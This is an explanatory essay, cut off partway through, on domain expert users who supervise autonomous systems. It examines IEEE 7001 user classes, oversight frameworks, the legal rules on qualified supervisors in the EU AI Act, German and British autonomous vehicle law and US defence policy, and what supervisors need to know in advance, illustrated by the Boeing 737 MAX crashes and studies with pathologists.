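# Domain expert users of autonomous systems: their duty to supervise and the information they need

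## Who counts as a domain expert user

A domain expert user is trained in the work that an autonomous system does and is responsible for operating or supervising the system. Examples include airline pilots, clinicians who use diagnostic software, remote operators of vehicles, and programmers who delegate work to AI agents. Researchers have studied such users for decades, at first mainly in cockpits and control rooms. Such users now also work in hospitals, banks and software companies.

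A radiologist in an emergency department is an example of a domain expert user. A patient arrives after a fall, and a software tool analyses the head CT scan, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. The radiologist looks at the flags and the images, then quickly decides what should happen next. If she sees a bleed that the tool missed, she reports it. If the tool has flagged a harmless shadow, she has to overrule it, or the patient may undergo an unnecessary intervention. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scenario to illustrate a general framework for human oversight.

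### The basic terms

The scan tool is autonomous in the technical sense, even though a doctor is responsible for every diagnosis. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a draft engineering standard, reports a definition of an autonomous system as one that can make decisions itself in response to some input, with more or less human intervention. The system does not have to run alone or have a body, so the definition covers medical diagnosis software and chatbots as well as driverless cars. It also covers AI agents, which are AI models that carry out a task through many actions with software tools.

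The same draft defines transparency as a transfer of information from the system or its designers to a particular person. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action or decision, and in a form that is meaningful to the recipient. Because designers count as a source, a good manual or a record of testing can make a system more transparent even if the machine displays nothing new. Because the form has to suit the recipient, the same screen can be transparent to a radiologist but not to her patient. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) quotes a later version of the definition, which adds a warning against information that is technically true but framed to mislead. An explanation is narrower than transparency, since it is an account of why the system produced one particular output or action.

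A supervisor is a domain expert user while she is watching the system and able to intervene. Gaube and colleagues base their definition of human oversight on the same two activities, monitoring and intervening, and add that oversight must be deliberate. Somebody must assign the job to named people and train them for it. A nurse who happens to glance at the screen and notices something odd is not the tool's supervisor, even though she has helped the patient.

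The radiologist overrides the system when she decides to replace or stop what it has decided. To do this in time, she needs situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, makes this harder. The tool's operating limits are the conditions for which its makers designed and tested it, and a scan from an unusual machine or a very young patient may fall outside them. In EU law, the company that supplies the tool is its provider, and the hospital, which uses it professionally, is its deployer.

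### The user classes in IEEE 7001

The draft became IEEE 7001-2021, *Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international body of engineers. It applies to physical systems such as care robots and non-physical ones such as diagnostic software, with particular attention to systems that can cause harm. Its purpose is to set testable levels of transparency for the different groups of people who deal with a system.

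The standard divides users into non-expert users, domain expert users and superusers. A non-expert user, or lay person, uses the system or is affected by it without training in its field, like a patient who reads an automated result on her phone. A radiologist has that training and is a domain expert user. A superuser is an expert in the system itself, such as a specialist who configures the tool for the hospital and knows its faults, whether or not he can read a scan.

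This division matters because the published accounts of the standard mostly leave it out. Winfield and colleagues list five groups: end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. They count end users and the public as non-experts and the other groups as experts. These experts inspect a system before its release or after an accident, and none of them works with it day to day. A doctor who uses a system is therefore grouped with the owner of a care robot, and the paper's examples of what users need come from the care robot (for instance, a simple answer to "why did you do that?"). IEEE's own summary, *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, likewise treats users as one group who need a simple, straightforward account. An earlier Robohub article, *The infrastructure of life part 2: transparency*,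 sketches the same five groups as work in progress. It observes that nobody would expect a patient to understand the reasons for a recommended treatment as her doctor does, but it still puts all users into one group.

The definition of the non-expert class is also loose. As Schor and colleagues reproduce it, the class includes both people who have brief contact with a system and people who deal with one daily. Read literally, this includes a radiologist who uses the scan tool on every shift. The classes must therefore differ by training rather than frequency of use, but the definition doesn't mention training, which is only implied by the name "non-expert".

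Some research has applied the standard, at least to lay users. Schor and colleagues interviewed 22 designers about its recommendations for non-expert users, who in this study were video creators and loan applicants. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* reports experiments that followed its specifications for non-experts, the general public and bystanders by adding information during the interaction, supporting gestures from the robot and signs in the room. Signs and gestures suit a customer meeting a service robot but would be of little help to the technician responsible for several such robots. A designer who assumes a single class of "users" has no reason to notice this difference.

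### Knowledge of the field, knowledge of the system, and authority

The phrase "expert user" often fails to distinguish knowledge of the field, knowledge of the system, and authority to intervene, which a person can have in any combination. A neuroradiologist may know a great deal about brain haemorrhage but nothing about the images used to train a tool that detects it. The engineer who trained the tool may be unable to tell a bleed from a calcification. A trainee might have a fair amount of both kinds of knowledge and still lack permission to change a signed report.

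*LLM-FACETS* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models, distinguishes technical experts from domain experts. Its example of a technical expert is a machine-learning engineer debugging a system that answers questions from retrieved documents, and its example of a domain expert is a clinical pharmacologist checking such a system's answers about drug interactions. The engineer uses the probabilities that the model assigned to each fragment of text, and measures that trace a false claim back to a failed retrieval. The pharmacologist gets scores for how well the answers rest on authoritative sources, and a check on whether several independent judges agree. She then produces a structured report for the technical team. I think most clinicians would find this realistic, since people who can recognise a dangerous answer can seldom repair the model themselves.

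Authority also varies separately. Tomsett and colleagues (2018) distinguish six roles around a machine-learning system, and Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, illustrates them with a bank's loan assessment. The operator gives the system its inputs and receives its outputs. At the bank, this is a teller who types in an applicant's income, date of birth and address, and reads off a risk score. The executor makes the decision informed by that output. This is a back-office employee who approves or refuses the loan, perhaps without ever touching the program. The other four roles are the system's builders, its auditors, the applicant, and the earlier customers whose records the system learned from. Zednik points out that the teller needs to know little more than what kind of data goes into each field and which number to pass on. The radiologist, by contrast, is the executor and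 usually the operator too.

Operating an autonomous system is weak evidence of domain expertise. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, a systematic review, examined who operates such robots when they are not fully autonomous. Professionals from the field, such as therapists, hotel staff and police officers, operated them in 22.7% of the publications, the people the robots were meant to serve in 36.4%, and researchers in the remaining 40.9%. Researchers often operate the robots in research trials, so these shares are a poor guide to ordinary use, but they show that an operator is not always a domain expert.

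Suresh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* that a person's knowledge should be described separately from their role. They classify it by whether it is formal, practical or personal, and by whether it concerns machine learning, the subject matter of the data or the wider setting. This suits supervisors better than a single scale from novice to expert, because a ward doctor with no formal training in statistics may have learned over many night shifts to recognize when the tool goes wrong.

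### Where the supervisor sits

Gaube and colleagues take the organisation's perspective. Their framework has a task layer, which contains the work, the AI system, any people doing the work with it and the rules they work under. An oversight layer surrounds the task layer and has its own people, technology and rules. Overseers in this outer layer monitor the task layer and intervene in it.

In the head-scan example, the radiologist who reads the images with the tool's help belongs to the task layer. A senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses belongs to the oversight layer, as does a clinical safety officer who watches for drift, a change in the system's performance over time. Both radiologists have the same professional training, but the first judges whether a particular patient is bleeding, while the second judges whether the department's diagnoses are sound. To do this, the auditor needs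 recorded decisions, alerts about possible misdiagnoses, time set aside for review and a way to communicate with her front-line colleagues.

One person can hold several of the framework's roles, however. When the radiologist corrects an error in an AI-generated report, she is also carrying out what Gaube and colleagues call real-time oversight, controlling single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight means reviewing many cases and changing the system or the way people work with it, as when a developer notices drift and retrains the model. Compliance oversight involves enforcing legal and contractual duties. For example, a hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to demand retraining. A developer or compliance officer can thus be an overseer without being a domain expert user.

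Authority differs between these kinds of oversight. The radiologist can rewrite one report, but if she notices that the tool keeps missing the same sort of bleed, she has to pass the pattern on. In the framework's example, a governance committee then restricts the tool to certain patients, and a clinical lead suspends its use for the affected conditions. Gaube and colleagues list authority among the things an overseer needs to be able to act, along with skill, willingness, situation awareness and coordination with others. The intervention must also be feasible in the time available. They warn that a badly designed arrangement gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it. Adding overseers does not always help. When they applied their template to a hiring system, they found a risk that two formally designated overseers would each leave the problem to the other.

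They consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, she recognises that a system has gone wrong while still running and decides whether to override it. In synergy, she corrects the wrong outputs and leaves the right ones alone, well enough that person and system together outperform either one alone. A radiologist who constantly overrides the tool might catch every bleed it missed and still fall short of synergy, because some of her corrections would introduce errors.

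### Hard cases

It is more sensible to treat a car owner using driver assistance as a lay person given a supervisor's task by the design than as a domain expert user. She does resemble an expert user in that she has a licence to drive and can brake or steer whenever she likes. Most levels of driving automation also still require a human to carry out some driving tasks while the automation is on (ISO, 2020). But unlike the safety driver at a self-driving car company, she was not recruited for her driving experience or employed to supervise the car. Her licence shows that she can drive by hand, which is useful at handover, but it is no evidence that she can monitor an automated system for an hour on a motorway.

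A parent running a child's insulin system is harder to classify. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor reads the child's glucose, an algorithm calculates the dose and a pump delivers it. The parent can stop the pump, and may well have learned from a clinic how to calculate doses and treat low blood sugar. She also has what Suresh and colleagues would call personal knowledge of this child, for example on a sports day or with a fever, which no specialist can match. But she has the job because she is the parent, any training came afterwards, and she has no broader medical knowledge beyond the routine of dosing one child. "Lay person" is the less misleading label, provided that designers do not take it to mean incompetent. The distinction depends on the kinds of knowledge a user has, so a clinic could bring her some way towards being a domain expert by teaching her more.

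A user may be a domain expert in only part of a task. Suppose a programmer who has written Python for a decade asks an AI agent for a component in Rust, a language she barely reads. She has professional training, and she can reject or undo the work. She can also judge whether the design is reasonable, whether the tests cover the right cases and whether the component belongs in the product. She is therefore a domain expert user for the design, but close to a lay person for the line-by-line code, because she cannot reliably tell whether a given line is correct.

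The programmer's case also raises a difficulty for how Gaube and colleagues rank their grades of effectiveness. Handover, which they rank as the least demanding, assumes an overseer who can do the task by hand. The programmer may detect an error because a test fails, yet be unable to write the correction herself. A supervisor's training therefore has to match the intervention her job requires, and her professional title only partly shows whether it does.

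## How law assigns supervision to qualified people

Lawmakers have taken different approaches to ensuring that supervisors are qualified. The European Union requires organisations to choose a competent overseer but mostly lets them decide what "competent" means. Germany sets the qualifications for one such job in an ordinance. The British statute on self-driving vehicles tries to avoid the need for a human to watch the vehicle, while the US Department of Defense relies on military training.

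### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies its oversight rules only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as hiring or credit scoring (Annex III). It can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess (Annex I). The radiologist's scan tool is a medical device, so it would normally be high-risk as a product. A programmer's AI agent usually fits neither description, in which case the Act doesn't require her employer to appoint anyone to oversee it.

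Article 14 is mainly a design duty on the provider. In the European Commission's *Article 14*, a text consolidated at 27 July 2026, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables its overseers to do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations properly, and monitor it well enough to detect and address anomalies and unexpected performance;
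- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

For the radiologist, the power to disregard the output matters most. A stop button matters a great deal for a system that acts without waiting for a person, but it adds little to a tool that only gives her a probability. Article 14 requires that the overseer be "enabled" to do these things, so a provider complies by making them possible, and nothing in the article obliges the overseer to do them. The requirement on automation bias is especially modest, since a person can be aware that people over-rely on such tools and still over-rely on this one.

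The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. It must also supply instructions for use under Article 13. But the deployer chooses the overseer, and Article 26(2) requires it to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The article doesn't define these terms. On a sensible reading, a hospital would breach it by appointing a radiologist who had no permission to overrule the tool, and probably also by giving her only a few seconds per scan, because time is a kind of support. Article 26(3) otherwise leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources.

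The hospital is responsible if it appoints an unsuitable overseer. Article 99 of the Act sets the maximum fine for breaching a deployer's duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower maximum for small firms. It sets no fine for the overseer, although her employer or professional body may discipline her. The deployer must also suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, which few overseers could do alone, when it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used according to the instructions.

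#### Private users and the two-person check

The Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses an AI system in a personal non-professional activity. A parent who runs a child's automated insulin system at home is therefore not a deployer, and Article 26 does not require anyone to check that she is competent. The European Committee for Standardization's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* reproduces the Act's definition.

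A non-binding guide to Article 14 by AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI, uses a smart insulin pump as one of its examples. A faulty blood reading leads the system to propose the wrong dose, which the patient injects without a doctor having supervised the prescription. The guide describes this as a failure of medical oversight. In many homes, though, no doctor is present when the pump calculates a dose. The provider still has to design the pump for effective oversight, but the training that a deployer would owe its staff has to come from the clinic or the manufacturer, under other law or as good practice.

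Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Because both must confirm the match, neither can simply leave the problem to the other, which is what Gaube and colleagues feared in their hiring example, but each could still be careless in the expectation that the other will be careful. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and such systems seem most likely to be used in these fields.

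#### Later dates and gaps between sectors

None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I, which include the scan tool. According to the recitals, the rules were postponed because standards were late and national authorities were not ready. The consolidated text of Article 14 has no passage marked as amended.

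Even after those dates, many existing systems will be exempt. If a manufacturer lawfully sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as the design stays the same. The exemption in Article 111(2) covers "operators", which the Act defines to include deployers, so a private clinic using such a model would not owe the Article 26 duty either. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline.

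The Omnibus also now lets the Commission limit Article 14 and certain other requirements for products such as medical devices, where product law already gives at least equal protection. The Commission can't limit Article 26 in this way, so the hospital must still appoint someone competent.

Most of the Act does not apply directly to aircraft, road vehicles or, since the Omnibus, machinery. Instead, the EU will write requirements matching Articles 8 to 15 into each sector's law, with some additional articles for machinery. Article 26 is not among them, so the design duties will carry over to these sectors, but the duty to appoint a competent overseer will not, unless sectoral law supplies one. Aviation has pilot licensing, but a factory that installs an AI-controlled press would have to rely on general workplace safety law, which wasn't written with this kind of supervision in mind.

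The general training duty in Article 4 might have filled some of this gap, but the Omnibus weakened it. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. It now requires them to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, and they need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. The requirement of "competence" in Article 26(2) is therefore more important, because it applies to the person actually appointed.

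#### The standards

Providers normally show that they comply with an EU product rule by following a harmonised standard. Once the Official Journal cites the standard, authorities presume that a product made to it conforms. The standard for human oversight was going to be prEN 18229-1 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard), and AESIA's guide still gives its old title, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The drafters have since split it, and Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official standards portal, lists logging as part 1, transparency as part 2 and human oversight as part 3.

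prEN 18229-1 now covers only logging, but it still has some bearing on supervision because it requires logs that help deployers monitor a system. CEN submitted it to its members for enquiry on 28 May 2026 and plans to publish it on 30 May 2027. The part on oversight is slightly behind. DIN, the German standards institute, published it as a draft in August 2026 (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026) and invited comments until 7 October 2026. If the members respond favourably, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two European standards bodies responsible, may skip the usual formal vote and leave any comments for the next version.

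The oversight draft will not settle what competence means. DIN says it is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and is not specific to any sector. The contents list published by DIN has headings on overload, training material for overseers and testing for automation bias, but its only heading on competency is for the people who review biometric matches. A European competence standard, EN 18274:2026, already exists for professional AI ethicists.

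### Road vehicles in Germany and Great Britain

German law requires driverless vehicles to have a technical supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*), a natural person who can deactivate a vehicle remotely and approve manoeuvres for it. The vehicle's keeper, in practice usually the company that runs it, must make sure that someone does this job. The vehicle must also have an official operating permit and stay within an approved operating area.

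The supervisor does not drive and need not watch the road continuously. Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane and the vehicle could pass it only by crossing a solid line. Under the Road Traffic Act, which Fischer (2025) quotes in slides for a conference on vehicle approval, the vehicle must put itself into a minimal-risk state, such as a safe stop, propose possible manoeuvres to the supervisor, and send her enough data to judge the situation. She must assess the proposal and approve it if it would not endanger traffic. She must also deactivate the driving function at once when the system signals that this is necessary, respond to signals about its technical condition, and contact the passengers when the vehicle enters a minimal-risk state. Unlike the EU's overseer, she is limited in what she can order, because the vehicle must refuse any manoeuvre that would endanger people and stop safely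 instead.

The *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022), the German transport ministry's ordinance on approving and operating autonomous vehicles, sets out the supervisor's qualifications. The 2021 draft required, roughly, an engineer or a state-certified technician in a field such as vehicle or electrical engineering. The final ordinance still requires formal technical training, along with a driving licence for the type of vehicle and instruction on the system. The Road Traffic Act obliges the manufacturer to offer that instruction. Germany thus puts more weight on knowledge of the system than on long driving experience. This suits a supervisor who evaluates a machine's proposals and technical faults, although judging whether it is safe to pass a van is surely a driver's skill.

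Bitkom (2021), the German digital industry association, began its detailed comments on the draft with the requirements for the technical supervisor and warned that parts of the draft would considerably restrict the economic use of autonomous vehicles. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) called the ordinance a milestone but complained that Germany was stuck between trials and regular operation. These complaints are weak evidence that the qualification was set too high, because an industry group has an interest in cheaper staffing and a stalled market can have many causes. They do show the kind of pressure that a fixed qualification attracts. Parliament last amended the ordinance through a law of 12 May 2026.

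If a poorly qualified supervisor causes an accident, the vehicle's keeper is the first to be held liable. German law holds the keeper liable, without proof of fault, for harm the vehicle causes in operation, and the keeper's compulsory insurance must also cover the supervisor.

Great Britain has taken almost the opposite approach. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car that needs a watchful driver is therefore not self-driving in law, and its driver keeps all of a driver's responsibilities. In effect, a manufacturer cannot call a car self-driving while relying on the owner to catch its mistakes.

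In some cases the Act still gives a role to a person in the car, called the user-in-charge. She is in a position to control the vehicle but is not doing so while the self-driving feature is engaged. She takes on the role without being appointed. She needs to be licensed and fit to drive, because the vehicle may issue a transition demand, a request that she take back control within a set period. She has broad immunity from criminal liability for the way the vehicle drives until that period ends, when she becomes responsible as a driver again. Most users-in-charge will be lay people, so it seems right that the Act requires them to respond to a clear request rather than to detect errors.

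For vehicles with no user-in-charge, the Act provides for an organisation to be licensed as the operator. The licensing regulations must deal with its repute, finances and ability to do the job, including how it detects and responds to problems during a journey. The Act does not set a qualification for the staff who monitor the vehicles on screens. A separate company, the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible to the regulator for how the vehicle drives, and the regulator can impose fines or suspend an authorisation. Much of this depends on secondary legislation. In 2025 the government planned to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026.

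### Trained operators in the US Department of Defense

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and replaced it with a revised version in January 2023. The directive binds the department's own staff. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

The 2023 version requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, give them transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. The military departments are responsible for training and doctrine, which should teach operators and commanders how the system works, what it can do and where its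 limits are. Training must reflect realistic conditions, including what an adversary might do to the system. These requirements are more specific than Article 26(2) because they state what the person must learn, but they set no training hours, examination or grade.

The word "appropriate" has no fixed meaning either. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the US delegation called it a flexible term and denied that a single level of human judgment suits every weapon. A commander may exercise judgment by deciding where and when to activate a system, even if nobody approves each target or watches the system fire. The directive's "human judgment" therefore requires less than supervision does. Some systems, such as certain ship defences against incoming missiles, do have a supervisor who can override them. The directive exempts some of these from the senior review that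 other autonomous weapons must pass before development and again before fielding.

People who authorise, direct or operate such weapons must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The directive itself sets no penalty for a bad appointment, so the consequences come through the chain of command and military law.

### The case for leaving competence to each sector

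The AI Act covers hiring managers, border officials and radiologists, and no single certificate could suit them all. A general standard would probably be too vague to help, or would require everyone to take a short course in AI, which would show little about whether a radiologist can recognise a bleed the system missed. Medical and aviation authorities already examine people in the underlying work, and they can change a syllabus much faster than the EU can change a regulation. The Act defers to sector rules in one place. A bank that complies with the governance rules of financial services law satisfies part of the monitoring duty in Article 26(5).

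Germany's experience supports this argument to some extent. Under its ordinance, companies know whom they can hire. But the ordinance locks in a view of the job formed before anyone had much experience running driverless fleets. If the work turns out to need good dispatchers more than engineers, the government will have to amend it.

The argument for leaving competence to the sector is much weaker for work with no licensing body. Nobody licenses recruiters to overrule a system that ranks job applicants, so each employer would decide who is competent, and employers save money by appointing someone cheap. Here the law could test how well overseers perform without requiring a diploma. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper on Article 14, considers approaches ranging from simple checklists to expensive empirical studies of whether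 oversight works in a given application. A checklist can confirm that a recruiter attended a course, but to find out whether she notices when the system wrongly rejects good candidates, somebody would have to give her such cases and count how many she catches. Regulators could reasonably reserve that expense for systems whose errors do serious harm and whose overseers have passed no professional examination.

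The regimes compare as follows.

| Regime | Who appoints the supervisor | Qualification required | What the supervisor must be able to do | Who answers for a bad appointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028) | The deployer | "Necessary" competence, training and authority, all undefined | Understand, monitor and interpret the system; override or stop it | The deployer, through fines; the provider answers for the design |
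| Germany, technical supervisor | The vehicle's keeper | Formal technical training, a driving licence and instruction on the system | Assess and release manoeuvres; deactivate the vehicle; contact passengers | The keeper, who is liable without proof of fault |
| Great Britain, user-in-charge | Nobody; she takes the role herself | A driving licence and fitness to drive | Take back control after a transition demand | No appointer; she is responsible as a driver once the transition period ends |
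| Great Britain, no user-in-charge | The licensed operator | None in the Act for individual staff; regulations may add one | Depends on the licence; the operator must detect and respond to problems | The licensed operator, through its licence |
| US Directive 3000.09 | The military chain of command | Training on the particular system, with no fixed level | Understand the system's status; activate and deactivate functions; exercise "appropriate" judgment | Commanders and operators, under military law and discipline |

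## What a supervisor must know before the system runs

No matter how lawmakers define competence, a supervisor cannot learn everything she needs by watching the system. She must know some facts beforehand, because a failure may leave her no time to look them up, or because nothing on the screen would prompt her to try.

### Seven things to know in advance

Knowing the system's purpose helps the supervisor decide whether to use it for the case in front of her. Suppose a company built its head-scan tool to move urgent cases up a radiologist's worklist. The tool may do this well and still be a poor way to rule out a bleed, because its makers accepted some misses in return for fewer false alarms. A radiologist who knows this won't treat an unflagged scan as normal.

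A supervisor uses the system's operating limits to decide when to set it aside and do the work by hand, so she must be able to check whether a case falls within them. For example, she can check whether a patient is an adult, but not whether a scan "resembles the training data".

The tool's measured accuracy helps her decide how much weight to give an output she disagrees with. An overall figure can hide much worse results for, say, patients who have had brain surgery, so she needs the figure for cases like her own. She also needs to know how the tool tends to fail, so that she knows where to look. If it tends to miss thin bleeds along the skull, she should check there even when it flags nothing.

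She also needs to know what the system does when an input is faulty. Some systems stop or display a warning, while others carry on as if the input were good. This determines whether she can take the absence of a warning as a sign that the input is sound.

To stop the system properly, she has to know which control to use, whether the system will restart by itself, and what state it will leave behind. This affects when she intervenes and what she must then do by hand. She also needs to know what changed in the last update to decide which of her habits are still safe. Experienced users are at particular risk after an update because they have more habits to unlearn.

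### The Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX lacked several of these facts. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a false sensor reading.

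NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation board, explains why Boeing added MCAS to the 737 MAX. The MAX's engines were larger than those of its predecessor, the 737 NG, and tended to push the nose up further when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, was already high. If that angle gets too high, the wing stalls. Above a certain angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. It did so only with the flaps retracted and the autopilot off, when the pilots believed they were flying by hand.

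The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one per flight. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian authorities' final report on flight 610, explains that one of two flight computers controlled MCAS on each flight and used the sensor on its own side. One faulty sensor could therefore trigger MCAS even when the other was correct.

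Pilots could interrupt or reverse MCAS with the trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabilizer. But if the angle reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later. Pulling back on the control column, a pilot's most natural reaction to a falling nose, normally cuts off any automatic movement of a 737's stabilizer in the opposite direction. Boeing disabled this protection while MCAS was active because MCAS had to be able to work against the column.

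Neither the flight crew manuals nor the training covered MCAS. Pilots also had no procedure for a false angle-of-attack reading. In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted stabilizer movement and follow the existing procedure for a "runaway" stabilizer. In that procedure, pilots use two cutout switches to remove power from the stabilizer motor and then trim the aircraft by turning a wheel.

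Boeing's design also called for an "AOA DISAGREE" message whenever the two sensors differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds. The delivered software showed the message only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which about a fifth of airlines had chosen and Lion Air had not. KNKT reports that Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety, and scheduled a correction for 2020. A pilot who knew the message from the 737 NG could reasonably have taken its absence to mean that the sensors agreed.

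#### How the failure looked to the crews

On flight 610 the sensors already differed by about 21 degrees during the take-off roll, but nothing in the cockpit showed it. Just after lift-off the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of an approaching stall. Messages showed that the airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides. Yet the instruments showed the aircraft roughly level and fairly fast, which didn't fit a stall. MCAS began to act only after the crew retracted the flaps.

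The captain asked for the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The first officer began reading it about four minutes later, although the procedure was listed on the second line of the index on the handbook's cover. One step required a stable, trimmed aircraft, which MCAS prevented. The captain held altitude by repeatedly trimming the nose up, but he did not mention how much trimming the aircraft needed when he handed over control. The first officer trimmed too little. By the end he was pulling on the column with up to 103 pounds of force, and the aircraft was still descending.

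On the Ethiopian flight, the captain's sensor reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after lift-off, about 59 degrees above the other sensor's, and he got the same kind of warnings. His crew discussed the cutout switches and used them, but the stabilizer was still set nose-down, so they had to keep pulling hard on the control column. According to the NTSB, the flight data suggest that the motor had power again about 32 seconds before impact. MCAS then acted once more.

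A third crew had met the same fault and survived. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the captain used the cutout switches after several MCAS activations. He switched the power back on, saw the problem return, and switched it off again for the rest of the flight. This is the best evidence for Boeing's assumption, since he knew nothing about MCAS and still found the right control. But he had help. An extra pilot in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving, and the crew had discussed its earlier problems with an engineer before take-off.

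His lack of knowledge caused problems after landing. He reported the disagreeing speeds and altitudes and a warning light. He did not report the runaway stabilizer or the shaking column, which he took for a side effect of the speed problem, so the engineer worked on the wrong symptoms. KNKT concluded that if an AOA DISAGREE message had appeared, the crew would probably have reported it and the engineer would probably have checked the sensor. Boeing regarded the message as supplementary because it required no action from the pilots, but that leaves out the engineer's decision about what to check.

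Missing information was only part of the cause. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, notes that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, and they also criticised the crew's coordination and the airline's handling of earlier faults. Still, none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. Boeing had tested that assumption in a simulator by moving the stabilizer alone, without the shaking column or the disagreement messages that a failed sensor would also produce, so the test pilots faced a much clearer problem than the airline crews did.

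#### What changed before the aircraft returned

Nine days after the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered a revision of the flight manual to add the signs of a false angle-of-attack reading and instructions to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. The revision had been in force for four months when flight 302 crashed, so an accurate instruction in a manual was evidently not enough to make the failure survivable.

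Boeing then changed MCAS and updated the manuals and training. MCAS now turns on only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabilizer so far that the pilots can't counter it with the control column. When the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, it required the new software, a working alert for sensor disagreement, revised procedures and simulator training. The redesign matters most here because it reduced how much a pilot must know and do to survive a sensor failure.

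### What pathologists wanted to know

Pilots learned what they had needed to know after people had died, but a research team at Google asked its future users beforehand. For *Hello AI* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2019), the team interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI model's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for a particular prediction, the pathologists wanted to know the assistant's general strengths and weaknesses, what its designers had optimised it for, and its medical "point of view", such as whether it tended to grade cancers severely or leniently. They compared this to what they know about a colleague whose second opinion they seek. Interviews like these show what information experts ask for, but that information may not improve their work.

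The team later tested the idea in practice. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes a slide deck for 20 pathologists who were about to grade biopsies with and without the assistant. Standard performance measures were of little use to pathologists, because they did not know how their own performance compared. So the team measured general pathologists against the model and found that the model was better at telling the lowest grade group from the next one up. In the deck, the team advised pathologists who were unsure between the two to consider the assistant's suggestion carefully if it chose the lower, because they might be overgrading.

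Of the 17 pathologists who completed a survey afterwards, nine mentioned this advice. With the assistant, these nine graded 78% of cases accurately, against 72% for the other eight. Without it, the two groups were close, at 71% and 69%, so the first group were probably not just better pathologists. But they may have been more conscientious, and the team made the comparison only after the study, so the result is encouraging but doesn't prove that the advice caused the improvement.

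The pathologists asked how the model performed on difficult material such as crushed tissue. Nobody had labelled which samples were crushed, so the team had to collect new labels before it could calculate an answer. A provider who starts writing the instructions when the product is finished may find that nobody has measured what its users most need to know.

### What the AI Act requires in the instructions

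Article 13 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must include:

- the provider's identity and contact details;
- the system's intended purpose;
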